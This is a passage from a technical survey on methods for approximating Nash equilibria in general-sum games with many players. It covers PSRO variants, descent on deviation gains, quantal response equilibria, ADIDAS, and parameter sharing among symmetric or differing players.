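The experiments also tested only the solver. They used exact best responses and exact payoff tables, which left out the two parts of PSRO that take the most computation. The new rule has no convergence guarantee. Random payoffs lack the structure of an auction or an economy. Of the 18 card and board games in the same study, only three have more than two players, and all three are small versions of poker.

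Most other recent work on PSRO, such as *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2026), covers only two-player games, though some of the ideas would be valuable with more players. In *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response*, Bighashdel, Simão and Oliehoek (2026) let all players learn their best responses from one shared set of recorded games. In principle, this divides the number of training games needed by the number of players. But games recorded under the current mixtures rarely show what happens when a player tries something new. In their best fix, each player follows its partly trained new policy about half the time while recording. In two-player Leduc poker, this came close to PSRO's total gap with half the training games, and training the players separately in every tenth round removed the remaining difference.

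The result is provably an (ε + 2Rδ)-Nash equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games, where R is the range of payoffs, δ is the exploration share and ε is the error in the best responses. With δ = 0.5, which worked best, the bound exceeds R and so guarantees nothing. The count of games also leaves out the payoff table, which takes most of the computation when there are many players.

The simulation-free methods that Liu, Liu and colleagues review do without the payoff table. One of them, Anytime PSRO, learns each mixture during best-response training. It weights a stored policy by exp(η·S), where S is the policy's average result against the learner in recent games and η is a step size. Liu and colleagues add a limit on the number of stored policies and use the same results to decide which to drop. But this weighting favours policies that do well against the best responder, which makes a mixture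 harder to exploit only if one player's gain is the other's loss, so it would be the wrong objective in a general-sum game with seven players.

*Generative Evolutionary Meta-Solver (GEMS)* (2025) replaces PSRO's payoff table with estimates from sampled games, and its separate policies with a single network that generates policies on demand. In the paper's memory comparison, PSRO's table grows with the square of the number of policies, which is the two-player figure. With seven different players, the table grows with the seventh power, so GEMS could save far more memory.

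Another line of work keeps the empirical game but adds detail to it. A table of whole policies omits the order of moves and what each player knew when it moved. *Computing Perfect Bayesian Equilibria, with Application to Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2026) instead stores the empirical game as a tree and gives a solver for a stricter equilibrium that also requires sensible play in situations the equilibrium never reaches. This would address one objection from Lanctot and colleagues, that policies trained against an equilibrium learn nothing about the parts of the game it avoids.

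## Can the players' gain from deviating be minimised directly?

The algorithms described so far raise each player's payoff, and a researcher measures the total gap afterwards to see how well that worked. A search can also minimise the total gap itself. Written out, it is

Φ(σ) = Σᵢ [maxₐ uᵢ(a, σ₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(σ)]

This quantity is never negative, and it is zero exactly at the Nash equilibria. A program that reduces it to zero has therefore found an equilibrium, regardless of how many players there are or how much they differ. The hardness results still apply, so no efficient program of this kind can succeed on every game.

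### Descending on the gap

The maximum gives Φ kinks. As the other players' strategies shift, a different action becomes player i's best response, and the slope of Φ jumps where the two actions tie. The usual remedy is to find every player's current best response bⱼ, hold it fixed and differentiate what remains. For player i's strategy this gives

dᵢ = −∇ᵢ uᵢ(σ) + Σⱼ ∇ᵢ [uⱼ(bⱼ, σ₋ⱼ) − uⱼ(σ)]

where ∇ᵢ is the derivative with respect to σᵢ and the sum runs over the other players. Player i's own best-response payoff drops out because it doesn't depend on σᵢ. Away from a kink, dᵢ is the exact gradient, since a small change in σ leaves every best response as it was. At a kink, any of the tied actions will do, and the result is a subgradient, the slope of one of the pieces that meet there.

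The search then moves σᵢ a small step against dᵢ. The first term is the ordinary policy gradient, which raises player i's own payoff. The sum, which the ordinary policy gradient lacks, pushes player i towards strategies that leave the other players with less to gain from deviating.

Matching pennies shows what the extra term does. Let x be the first player's probability of heads minus its probability of tails, and y the same for the second player. The payoffs are xy and −xy, the best responses earn |y| and |x|, and the total gap is |x| + |y|. The first player's own gradient moves x in proportion to y, which makes ordinary learners circle the equilibrium. The extra term contains the same quantity with the opposite sign, so the two cancel and x moves straight towards zero. The slope stays at 1 all the way, though, so the steps have to shrink, because a fixed step size overshoots and bounces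 around the equilibrium.

With general payoffs, the total gap Φ need not be convex, so descent may stall before Φ reaches zero. In Battle of the Sexes, Φ is zero when both friends go to Bach and when both go to Stravinsky, but it is 0.5 at the midpoint, where each tosses a coin. A convex function can't rise between two of its minima. Descent from the midpoint does reach zero, but it stops at the mixed equilibrium, which is the worst of the three equilibria for both friends.

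Wang, Yan and colleagues tested this descent on payoff tables in *Approximating N-Player Nash Equilibrium through Gradient Descent* (2025, first presented in 2020). They add a dummy player with a single action who receives minus the sum of everyone else's payoffs, the same device as the bystander in Battle of the Sexes. All payoffs then sum to zero, so the loss is the sum of the players' best-response payoffs. A softmax function, which turns any list of numbers into probabilities, keeps the strategies valid.

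The experiments used games with random payoffs between 0 and 1, ten actions per player and two to six players, with 100 games per size. After 1,000 steps, the proposed method had a smaller ε (the most any player could gain by deviating) than fictitious play or regret matching at every size except a two-player game with three actions. On GAMUT, a collection of standard game types, it was best on nine types with three or more players, including congestion games and a many-player prisoner's dilemma. Fictitious play also did fairly well on GAMUT, and regret matching did badly.

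The large random games are weaker evidence than they look. With six players and ten actions each, the payoff of an action against uniformly random opponents is an average of 100,000 random numbers, so all ten actions yield almost exactly 0.5. Players who choose uniformly at random could therefore gain only about 0.001 to 0.002 by deviating. This would also explain why Wang and colleagues found that ε sometimes got smaller as the games grew.

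The convergence proof covers few games with more than two players. It requires each player's payoff from a fixed action to be a convex function of the other players' strategies. In two-player zero-sum games this function is linear, and therefore convex. But when a payoff depends on what two other players do together, it contains products of their probabilities, and a product such as xy is not convex.

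### Quantal response equilibria

One way around a bad landscape is to start with an easy version of the game and change it gradually into the real one. The easy version comes from the randomness bonus of the regularised methods. If player i receives uᵢ(σ) + τH(σᵢ), where H is entropy and τ sets the size of the bonus, its best response is unique:

σᵢ(a) = exp(uᵢ(a, σ₋ᵢ)/τ) / Σ_b exp(uᵢ(b, σ₋ᵢ)/τ)

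In a logit quantal response equilibrium (QRE), every player responds to the others by giving better actions more probability, while giving every action at least some. McKelvey and Palfrey introduced QRE in 1995 as a model of people who make mistakes but make worse ones less often.

When τ is very large, payoffs hardly matter and the only QRE is nearly uniform play. As τ falls, the QRE in almost all games traces a single continuous path from uniform play to one particular Nash equilibrium, the limiting logit equilibrium. In a lopsided version of matching pennies, for example, the first player gets 9 if both coins show heads, 1 if both show tails and 0 otherwise. The second gets 1 if the coins differ and 0 if they match.

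| τ | First player shows heads | Second player shows heads | Total gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 0.89 | 0.31 | 0.47 |
| 0.1 | 0.61 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.10 | 0.002 |
| 0 (Nash equilibrium) | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0 |

The first player starts at the correct strategy, moves away from it, and then returns. At τ = 1, heads looks attractive to the first player because the second player still shows heads too often.

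Players who keep responding to each other by this formula would follow the path only part of the way. In the example, their responses settle at τ = 1, but at τ = 0.1 each player reacts so sharply that they circle the QRE and never reach it. *Endogenous Barriers to Learning* (2023) studies this loss of stability in general. As players become more sensitive to payoffs, the response process can become unstable, and the path it was following may end there or jump to another stable branch.

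Numerical path-followers avoid the problem by treating the path as a curve, stepping along it and correcting back onto it. Gambit, a standard game theory library, includes such a method. Ganzfried reports that it was the only algorithm in the library to solve three-player Kuhn poker with four cards, which took 2.5 minutes. It isn't fully reliable even on small games. *A Characterization of Sequential Equilibrium through ε-Perfect γ-Sequential Equilibrium* (2025) found that Gambit's tool and a related method had difficulty reaching the desired accuracy on the paper's test games. *A Sequence-Form Path-Following Method for Selecting Normal-Form Perfect Equilibria* (Hou, Cao and colleagues, 2026) constructs a smooth path for sequential games using a compact description of each player's strategy, where earlier versions needed a list of whole policies. All these methods use exact payoffs, so they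 can't be used when the payoff table has billions of entries.

### ADIDAS

Gemp and colleagues designed ADIDAS (average deviation incentive descent with adaptive sampling) for the case where nobody can fill in the table. It combines the path with descent on the total gap:

1. Every player starts with uniform play, under a bonus large enough that uniform play is nearly a QRE.
2. The program descends on the total gap of the game *with* the bonus, sampling payoffs as it needs them.
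3. When the estimated gap falls below a threshold, it lowers τ and descends again from where it stands.

The bonus also removes the kinks, because the most player i can get becomes τ·log Σₐ exp(uᵢ(a, σ₋ᵢ)/τ), a smooth function that approaches the ordinary maximum as τ falls to zero.

The convergence argument for the version with exact gradients makes four assumptions. The path must be unique and never double back, because on a path that doubles back τ would have to rise before it could fall further. A small cut in τ must move the QRE only a bounded distance. Each QRE must have a region of some minimum size around it from which descent leads to it. The descent at each level must run long enough to reach the QRE. If these assumptions hold and the cuts in τ are small enough, each solution lies in the region from which descent leads to the next, and the search ends at the limiting logit equilibrium.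 The assumptions concern equilibria that the user doesn't yet know, so the user can't check them for a large game before running the search.

For each update, ADIDAS draws one action for every player. Then, for each pair of players, it simulates every combination of their actions while the others keep the actions drawn. With seven players and 21 actions each, there are 21 pairs and 441 combinations per pair, so an update takes 9,261 simulated games. These games give the 18,522 payoffs counted earlier, which form a polymatrix approximation of the game around the current profile.

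### Why sampled best responses mislead

Sampling causes a problem here that the policy gradient doesn't have. Suppose a player has three actions and faces an opponent who chooses left or right with equal probability:

| Action | Payoff against left | Payoff against right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The best response is C. But if a program draws one of the opponent's actions and responds to that, it picks A half the time and B half the time, never C. It also overestimates the gap. The sampled maxima average 1, so a player already playing C appears to be missing a gain of 0.4 when the true gain is zero. Drawing more single samples doesn't help, because every one has the same error. The program has to average the payoffs *before* it takes the maximum. If it averages over 100 draws, it picks the wrong action about 4% of the time.

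The size of the bias depends on τ. At τ = 10, the correct response to the opponent's mixture gives C a probability of 0.3356, and the average of the responses to single samples gives it 0.3353. At τ = 0.1, the figures are 0.58 and 0.02. A search that starts with a large bonus therefore has almost unbiased estimates at first, but the bias becomes a problem towards the end, when accuracy matters most. To reduce it, ADIDAS responds to a running average of each action's payoffs. This average lags behind the players' changing strategies, so some bias remains, and Gemp and colleagues don't claim a guarantee for the sampled version.

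They tested it on games of increasing size. One had six players with five actions each. Two were versions of Colonel Blotto, in which players divide ten coins among several fields. The first version had four players and 66 ways to divide the coins, and the second had three players and 286 ways. The largest game was Diplomacy, with seven players each choosing among 21 programs. *Developing, Evaluating and Scaling Learning Agents in Multi-Agent Environments* (Gemp, Anthony and colleagues, 2022) describes the Diplomacy result as an approximation of the limiting logit equilibrium. Calculating the remaining gains from deviating exactly would require the whole table, so at this size the evidence for the result is a sampled estimate.

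### Losses that sampling does not bias

Gemp, Marris and Piliouras (2023), in *Approximating Nash Equilibria in Normal-Form Games via Stochastic Optimization*, removed the bias by changing the loss. At a QRE, the quantity

qᵢ(a) = uᵢ(a, σ₋ᵢ) − τ log σᵢ(a)

is the same for all of player i's actions, which is the softmax formula rearranged. Their loss is the sum, over players and actions, of the squared difference between qᵢ(a) and the player's average qᵢ. It contains no maximum. Squaring a noisy estimate would still cause bias, since the average of a square is larger than the square of the average, but multiplying two independent estimates of the same difference avoids it. One estimate of the loss needs 294 payoffs for seven players with 21 actions.

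Without the bonus, the search misses the equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma, because defecting yields 1 and cooperating yields 0 there, which makes the loss positive. With the bonus, a loss of zero means that the players are at a QRE, so the earlier limit of τ log m on each player's gain from deviating applies. With 21 actions and τ = 0.01, this limit is about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Plain stochastic gradient descent on this loss did better than earlier methods, including ADIDAS, in some of the same games. In Blotto it got stuck at a low but nonzero gap, which the paper attributes to saddle points, where the loss is flat but still falls in some directions. An analysis of small games cut from popular card and board games supports this, because where the players' gains were large, most flat points were saddles and few were local minima. So the landscape seems to slow descent more than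 trap it, at least in games of that size. When all seven applicable solvers in Gambit were given an hour on a four-player Blotto game, only a brute-force search for equilibria in which each player uses a single action returned anything.

The same paper proves that a systematic search of the whole strategy space finds a near-equilibrium under certain conditions. However, the bound is impractical with many players. With seven players and 21 actions, halving its error term takes about 10⁴⁵ times as many samples.

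Multiplying two noisy estimates also makes the loss very noisy. *Reducing Variance of Stochastic Optimization for Approximating Nash Equilibria in Normal-Form Games* (Meng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposed the Nash Advantage Loss, which needs only one estimate, cut the variance by several orders of magnitude and converged faster. However, it drops the terms that reduce the other players' gains. Its gradient for player i is minus the gradient of player i's own payoff with the bonus, plus a constant that has no effect on the strategy, which is the update of an independent learner with an entropy bonus. The strategies stop changing exactly at a QRE, but the update is not guaranteed to reduce the total gap on the way there, so it depends on the bonus to damp the cycling.

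*Tree-Based Stochastic Optimization for Solving Large-Scale Urban Network Security Games* (Zhuang, Meng and colleagues, 2025) applies this loss to games with too many actions to list. An attacker picks a route through a city's road network, and a team of defenders picks roads to guard. A neural network chooses the route one junction at a time, and the route's probability is the product of the probabilities of these choices. Finding an exact best response in these games is NP-hard, and PSRO performs worse with the inaccurate best responses that reinforcement learning finds, so a method that does not need best responses has a clear advantage. The paper's method outperformed the established methods on small and large networks. However, the defenders act as one player and the games are zero-sum, so the experiments provide little evidence about games with many players who have separate interests.

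### Poker with three players

Most of these methods work on one-shot games. Ganzfried's projected exploitability descent (PED) applies descent to a game with hidden cards and several moves. The variables are the probabilities that a player would assign to whole sequences of its own moves, such as "check with a king, then call". In three-player Kuhn poker with five cards, each player has 40 such sequences. Expected payoffs are linear in each player's sequence probabilities, so finding a best response is a linear program. In each iteration, PED solves this program for every player, holds the best responses fixed, takes a subgradient step, and moves the result to the nearest set of numbers that forms a valid strategy.

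PED minimises the sum of the players' gains, though Ganzfried judges the result by the maximum gain. With five cards and 20,000 iterations, minimising the sum ended with a maximum gain of 0.0016, while minimising the maximum directly ended with 0.0236, almost 15 times as much. Ganzfried's explanation is that the sum is smoother. The subgradient of the maximum concerns only the player who currently has most to gain, so a step can raise another player's gain.

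PED had mixed results against older methods. With five cards, counterfactual regret minimisation did very well for a few hundred iterations and then got much worse. Fictitious play improved quickly but unsteadily. PED improved slowly and almost without interruption. It ended level with fictitious play on the maximum gain from deviating and well ahead on the sum of the players' gains. With six cards, both older methods beat PED on both measures throughout the run.

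The best results came from running fictitious play for 1,000 iterations, then continuing with PED from the best profile found along the way. This brought both the maximum and the sum of the players' gains from deviating significantly below 10⁻⁴. Starting with regret minimisation worked less well, and 100 starting iterations were too few. This suggests that PED is poor at finding a good region from uniform play but refines well once it is in one. All of these results come from one family of very small games.

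### What direct minimisation requires

A player using reinforcement learning needs only its own rewards, but descent on the players' total gain from deviating requires every player's payoffs in one place, because each player's update includes the effect on the others' gains. A simulator can supply these payoffs, so this isn't a problem for computing an equilibrium, but the search path doesn't describe how independent firms or bidders would learn.

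Computing best responses is a larger obstacle. With three players, PED's 20,000 iterations required 60,000 best responses, which take little compute as small linear programs. If each were a reinforcement-learning run of 10,000 games, the same search would take 600 million games, and errors in the learned responses would affect every step. Three-player Leduc poker is already too large for PED, because the full list of sequences doesn't fit in memory. The losses without a maximum avoid best responses, but they depend on the bonus, and Gemp, Marris and Piliouras leave extending them to sequential games with hidden information to future work.

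Differences in payoff scale distort the total gap as a measure, and they also distort a search that minimises it, because the search works mostly on the players with the numerically largest payoffs. Gemp, Marris and Piliouras include a weight for each player in their loss, which a researcher could use to correct for this.

In a large simulated economy, direct minimisation is therefore most practical on the empirical game rather than on the simulation itself, as in the Diplomacy experiment. This gives PSRO a solver for general-sum games with many players that doesn't need a complete payoff table.

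## When can identical players share one policy?

Interchangeable players can share a policy as well as a payoff table. In parameter sharing, one neural network chooses actions for several players, basing each player's action on that player's own observations. This reduces the computation needed for training, but limits the search to profiles in which those players follow the same strategy. Its suitability therefore depends on whether an equilibrium of this kind exists and how it compares with the equilibria that sharing rules out.

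### Symmetries of a game

Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, defines a symmetry as a relabelling φ of all the players' actions that meets two conditions. It must send all of one player's actions to the actions of a single player, so it also relabels the players, sending player i to player π(i). And it must preserve payoffs:

uᵢ(a) = u_π(i)(φ(a)) for every player i and every combination of actions a

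Two players are interchangeable if some symmetry of the game maps one to the other. In the prisoner's dilemma, swapping the two players is a symmetry. In matching pennies, swapping them is a symmetry only if one player's coin is also turned over, as Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them*.

In a Markov game, the relabelling also covers states and observations. Wang and Lawry (2026), in *On Symmetry for Characterizing Agent Heterogeneity in Multi-Agent Systems*, require that it preserve the players' values under every strategy profile. A relabelling that preserves transitions, observations and rewards always does this. Expected payoffs from the start of the game match only if the relabelling also preserves the probabilities of the starting states. For example, two identical robots are interchangeable if each is equally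 likely to start next to the charger, but not if one always starts there.

### A symmetric equilibrium always exists

Nash proved that every finite game has an equilibrium that all the game's symmetries leave unchanged. In a symmetric game, all players use the same strategy in such an equilibrium.

The proof that a symmetric equilibrium exists uses a rule for adjusting strategies. Each player raises the probability of every action that would pay more than its current strategy, in proportion to the gain, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. The profiles that this rule leaves unchanged are exactly the equilibria. If the rule starts from a symmetric profile, interchangeable players have the same gains and make the same adjustments, so the new profile is also symmetric. The set of symmetric profiles includes uniform play, and the average of any two symmetric profiles is also in the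 set. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a continuous rule that maps such a set into itself must leave some point unchanged, and that point is a symmetric equilibrium.

A symmetric game can also have asymmetric equilibria. In the game of chicken, two drivers each swerve or go straight. With payoffs from Tewolde and colleagues, both get 0 if they both swerve and −10 if they both go straight. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 1. In two of the equilibria, one driver swerves and the other goes straight. In the symmetric equilibrium, each swerves with probability 0.9 and gets −0.1 on average. Drivers who share one policy can reach only the symmetric equilibrium.

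### What sharing does to training

With separate networks, a game between seven players gives each network one player's experience. A shared network learns from all seven:

θ ← θ + α · Σᵢ Gᵢ · ∇ log π(aᵢ | oᵢ)

Here oᵢ, aᵢ and Gᵢ are player i's observation, action and total reward. *Guidelines for Applying RL and MARL in Cybersecurity Applications* (2025) describes this as multiplying the training batch by the number of matching players. There is also only one network to store and update.

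The benefit of sharing can be large. *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative, Multi-Agent Games* (2021) compares MAPPO with and without sharing in StarCraft battles. With five marines against six, the median win rate was 89% with a shared network and 44% with separate ones. With six hydralisks against eight zealots, it was 88% and 11%. These results, from six training runs per setting, measure how well teams learned to beat a built-in opponent, not how close they came to equilibrium. Sharing also has a drawback in training, because the network learns from all the players' exploratory mistakes at once. *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines this problem.

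In a general-sum game, the policy that players learn to share can depend on which payoff the update increases. In the rule above, each player's reward affects only the probability of that player's own action. The update therefore raises one player's payoff while treating its copies as fixed, and in the prisoner's dilemma it leads the shared policy to defect, which is the equilibrium. Maximising the payoff that each player gets when everyone uses the policy would instead lead to mutual cooperation, as it does with QMIX.

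Sharing a policy also makes the result easier to test. In a symmetric game where everyone uses the same strategy, all players have the same deviation gain, so computing one best response is enough to measure it.

Adding the player's number to the network's input lets players share a policy without being restricted to symmetric profiles. Terry, Grammel and colleagues (2020), in *Parameter Sharing For Heterogeneous Agents in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a single policy with this input can represent any collection of separate policies. This works because no two players produce the same input, so the policy's behaviour for one player doesn't constrain its behaviour for another. A real network has limited capacity, and very different behaviours may still be hard for it to learn, especially when players differ in role or aims.

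### Two players who must choose differently

The simplest game in which sharing hurts has two players and two actions. Both players earn 1 if they choose different actions and 0 if they choose the same one. If both choose the first action with probability α, each expects

2α(1 − α)

which is at most 0.5, reached at α = 0.5. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Some Common Practices in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use this argument to show that no shared policy can be optimal here, since two players with fixed, different actions earn 1.

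Yet the profile in which both toss a fair coin is a Nash equilibrium. Against a coin-tosser, either action earns 0.5, so neither player can gain by changing alone. Suppose the first player raises its probability of the first action to 0.5 + d:

| The second player's probability of the first action | Payoff to each |
|---|---|
| Stays at 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Also rises to 0.5 + d | 0.5 − 2d² |
| Falls to 0.5 − d | 0.5 + 2d² |

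A shared policy can make only the change in the middle row, so this point is a peak for it. Separate policies can also make the change in the last row, so the same point is a saddle for them. Fu and colleagues prove that separate policies trained by policy gradient can reach the optimum. A small accidental difference between the players is enough to start their policies moving apart, because each player then gains by moving further from the other.

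The loss from sharing a policy can grow quickly with the number of players. *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kuba, Chen and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a team of n players that earns 1 only if the first half choose one action and the second half choose the other. The best shared policy earns 2/2ⁿ of the optimum, which is about 0.002 for ten players. The example is extreme because only two joint actions earn the reward. If any five-five split earned it, ten players choosing each action with equal probability would earn about 0.25 on average.

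Recent algorithms run into the same limit. Patil, Malegaonkar and Christensen (2026), in *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination*, trained six existing methods, including MAPPO, QMIX and independent PPO, on the two-player game with shared policies. All six earned 0.5 when the players sampled their actions, and 0 when each took its most probable action, since both then chose the same one. (For QMIX, sharing is only part of the problem. Fu and colleagues prove that factored values can't represent this game even with separate networks.)

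Patil and colleagues fixed this by having each player draw a random number and broadcast it. The network ignores players with lower numbers when it processes the others' information, so two copies of the same network get different inputs and can take different roles. Players using this method earned 1.0, but their choices are correlated through the numbers, so they no longer randomise independently. A policy trained with two players and three actions earned nothing when three players used it, and training failed to converge with five players.

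Players don't always need a random ranking. In a food-collecting task, the network did about as well without one, because the players stood in different places and their observations already gave them reasons to act differently.

### Teams with a common payoff

Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022) prove a general rule about games in which all players receive the same payoff, in *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria*. If no small symmetric change can improve a symmetric strategy profile, then no single player can improve on it either, even by a large change of strategy. A coin-tossing equilibrium that earns half the optimum is one example of this rule.

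The proof assumes the opposite, that one player could raise the payoff by switching to some action b. Suppose all k players who are interchangeable with that player each shift a small probability p to b. Usually nobody's action changes, and when somebody's does, it is nearly always just one player's. With k = 10 and p = 0.001, exactly one player switches in about 0.99% of games, and two or more switch in about 0.0045%. A switch by one player raises the team's payoff on average, and by symmetry it doesn't matter which player it is. Several simultaneous switches may lower the payoff, but for a small enough p they are too rare to cancel the gain. The small symmetric change therefore improves the profile, which contradicts the assumption that no such change could.

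The theorem requires a common payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation is the best symmetric profile, but a player who defects gains at the other's expense, so the proof fails. The theorem also extends to several competing teams, each with its own common payoff. If every team's profile is a symmetric local optimum against the other teams' current play, the profiles together form a Nash equilibrium.

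Emmons and colleagues also bound the effect of small errors. If every payoff changes by at most ε, the profile is still a 2ε-Nash equilibrium, which allows for teammates whose interests differ slightly. If the players' joint distribution over actions is within total variation distance δ of the optimum's, no player can gain more than 4δ times the largest absolute payoff by deviating alone. With payoffs between 0 and 1 and δ = 0.05, the bound is a loose 0.2. Small errors by many players can also add up to a large δ. The theorem assumes that players can move a little probability onto any single action, so the proof does not cover policies that draw continuous actions from, for example, a normal distribution.

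A low deviation gain is weak evidence that a shared policy is good for the team. From a symmetric local optimum, retraining one player at a time can't raise the team's payoff, so at least two players must change together to improve it.

Emmons and colleagues prove that, outside degenerate games, if a shared policy is locally optimal among shared policies, small changes that let players act differently can improve it only if it is randomised, and some such change always does. Suppose ten robots each choose a, b or c. They receive a reward of 1 if all choose a, slightly more than 1 if exactly one chooses b and the rest choose c, and 0 otherwise. The best shared policy is for all to choose a. It is slightly worse than the best asymmetric plan, but no small change improves it. If each robot instead chose b with probability 0.1 and c otherwise, they would achieve the better plan only 39% of the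 time.

To see how common unstable optima are, the researchers generated random common-payoff games with two to five players and two to five actions, 100 games for each size. They made 20 attempts to find the best symmetric profile of each game. Depending on the size of the game, between 36% and 60% of these profiles involved randomising and were therefore unstable. In games where the best outcomes always have everyone choosing the same action, none were unstable. A single attempt often missed the best profile and found it as little as 24% of the time in larger games, but the best of ten attempts found it at least 87% of the time.

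In the unstable random games, the researchers made a tiny change to the payoffs, chosen to do the most harm, and let all players switch to their best responses at once. The average payoff fell by 56% to 90%. The equivalent in the game of choosing differently is that both players decide the same action is very slightly better, choose it, and earn nothing.

### Finding symmetries and using them

The discussion so far has assumed that the researcher knows the game's symmetries in advance. Tewolde and colleagues study how hard they are to find. If symmetries can swap players but not rename actions, a program can find them all in time polynomial in the size of the payoff table. If actions can be renamed too, the problem is as hard as graph isomorphism, which asks whether two networks are the same apart from the names of their nodes and has no known polynomial-time algorithm. Both results assume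 a complete payoff table, which is impractical to build for large games, so in practice researchers rely on knowing how the simulator treats each player.

The next question is whether a symmetric equilibrium is harder to compute than any other:

| Kind of game | Any Nash equilibrium | One that respects given symmetries |
|---|---|---|
| General-sum | PPAD-complete | PPAD-complete |
| Common payoff | Easy: take the largest entry in the table | CLS-complete |
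| Two-player zero-sum | Polynomial time | Polynomial time |

CLS is a class of problems that includes finding a point where gradient descent stops. The middle row therefore means that gradient methods are roughly the best general tool for common-payoff games once the players must use the same strategy. In two-player zero-sum games, a solver can pick the equilibrium with the smallest sum of squared probabilities. This equilibrium is unique, so every symmetry of the game leaves it unchanged, and the solver doesn't have to find the symmetries. This approach depends on payoffs being linear in each player's strategy. *The Complexity of Symmetric Equilibria in Min-Max Optimization and Team Zero-Sum Games* (2025) proves that in more general symmetric min-max problems, finding even an approximate symmetric equilibrium that withstands small changes is PPAD-complete.

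An equilibrium can be much easier to find when a game has many symmetries. In rock-paper-scissors with any number of players, rotating the three actions leaves the game unchanged, so the only strategy that respects the symmetry is to choose uniformly. Nash's theorem guarantees an equilibrium that respects the symmetry, so choosing uniformly must be one. For the general case, Tewolde and colleagues give an algorithm whose running time includes the factor (wn)ʷ, where n is the number of players and w is the number of groups of interchangeable actions. With seven players and two groups, that factor is 196. With seven interchangeable players and 21 distinct actions, it is more than 10⁴⁵, so symmetry among the players alone is not enough to keep it small.

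Symmetry among actions can also change which strategy is sensible. In an example from Tewolde and colleagues, two strangers each choose a colour. Each gets 12 if both choose yellow, both blue or both green, 10 if both choose red, and nothing if they differ. Nothing distinguishes yellow, blue and green, so a player who respects the symmetry gives them equal probability. If both choose among those three at random, each gets 4 on average. The best symmetric strategy is to choose red, which gives each player 10.

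Gradient ascent could easily miss this. If both players choose red with probability r and split the rest equally among the other colours, each gets 10r² + 4(1 − r)², which has peaks at r = 0 and r = 1. From uniform play, where r = 0.25, the payoff rises as r falls, so gradient ascent ends at r = 0 with a payoff of 4. An ordinary shared network would probably do better in training, because it treats the players alike but not the colours. The network could settle on yellow by chance and earn 12, though a copy from another training run might have settled on blue.

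Repeated play removes much of the difficulty. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that players choose among the three colours at random in the first round. If they match, they repeat that colour. If not, each keeps its own last colour or copies the other's with equal probability until they match. On average, they lose about 1.3 rounds before settling on a colour worth 12. A similar rule works when players must choose differently. Both toss a coin until their actions differ and then repeat those actions, which loses one round on average. A shared policy can follow either rule if its input includes both players' past actions, so players may lose far less by sharing a policy in a long Markov game than in the one-shot version.

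## How can a search handle many players who differ?

Interchangeable players can share one policy, but a firm with low costs should not set the same prices as a firm with high costs, and a tax authority has little in common with a household. A search has to let such players behave differently while using less computation than training each one separately. The main approaches differ in what computation they save and what they assume.

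| Approach | Policies to train | What it assumes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate policy per player | One per player | Nothing about how alike the players are | Each policy learns only from its own player's experience |
| One network per type, with the player's parameters as input | One per type | Members of a type have the same kinds of observations and actions | Very different members can disturb one another's training |
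| Random roles | One for all roles | One policy can learn every role | The average hides a large gain in one role |
| Clusters and mean-field limits | One per group | Members are nearly alike, and none matters much alone | Differences within a group leave an error that more training can't remove |

### A separate policy per player

With separate policies, a game of a thousand players needs a thousand networks. Updating all the players at once can also make them worse off. *Heterogeneous-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhong, Kuba and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a two-player common-payoff game. Both players get 0 if both choose action 0, 2 if they choose differently, and −1 if both choose action 1. Suppose each currently chooses action 0 with probability 0.7. For each player, action 1 then yields 1.1 on average and action 0 yields 0.6, so both switch to action 1, and their payoff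 falls from 0.75 to −1. If they update in turn, the first player switches to action 1, the second then chooses action 0, and both get 2, the best outcome.

The method that Zhong and colleagues build on this, following Kuba and colleagues, uses an identity. The advantage of a joint action splits into one term per player:

A(s, a₁, …, aₙ) = Σⱼ Aⱼ(s, a₁, …, aⱼ₋₁, aⱼ)

The j-th term is what player j's action adds, given the actions of the players before it in the order, while the players after it follow their current policies. If every player picks an action with a positive term, the joint action is guaranteed to be an improvement. Unlike QMIX, the method doesn't require the team's value to have a special form.

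In each round, the algorithm puts the players in a random order and they update their policies one at a time. Each player chooses the policy that maximises its own term minus a penalty, given the new policies of the players before it. The penalty is C times the largest KL divergence between the player's old and new policies in any state. A player can always score zero by keeping its old policy, so the common return never falls. If every order has a fixed positive probability of being drawn, every limit point of the policies is a Nash equilibrium.

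The penalty coefficient C equals 4γ·max|A|/(1 − γ)², which is about 39,600 for a discount factor of 0.99 and advantages of up to 1, so it permits only tiny steps. The practical versions relax this. HATRPO limits the average policy change per update, and HAPPO clips the change, as PPO does. Both need only one joint critic, because each player can account for the updates made before its own by reweighting the recorded data. On benchmarks with players that differ, they generally beat the corresponding older methods, and their lead grew as the players became more different.

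All this depends on a common payoff, and even then the equilibrium may be poor. In the Climbing game, both players choosing B is an equilibrium with a payoff of 7, although 11 is available. General-sum games have no single return that every update can raise. In matching pennies, players who update in turn just undo each other's last move. *Low Variance Trust Region Optimization with Independent Actors and Sequential Updates* (2026) still treats only fully cooperative games. Separate policies for firms and households with opposed interests therefore have no better guarantee than ordinary independent learning.

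### One network per type

A middle course is to train one network for the firms and another for the households, and give each network the parameters of the player it is acting for, such as a firm's costs. Vadori, Ganesh and colleagues (2020) trained merchants this way in a simulated market in *Calibration of Shared Equilibria in General Sum Partially Observable Markov Games*. A merchant's inputs included its tolerance for holding a large stock. Some of these parameters were drawn from a probability distribution at the start of each episode, so the network learned to act for a range of merchants. More merchants of the same kind can then join without another network.

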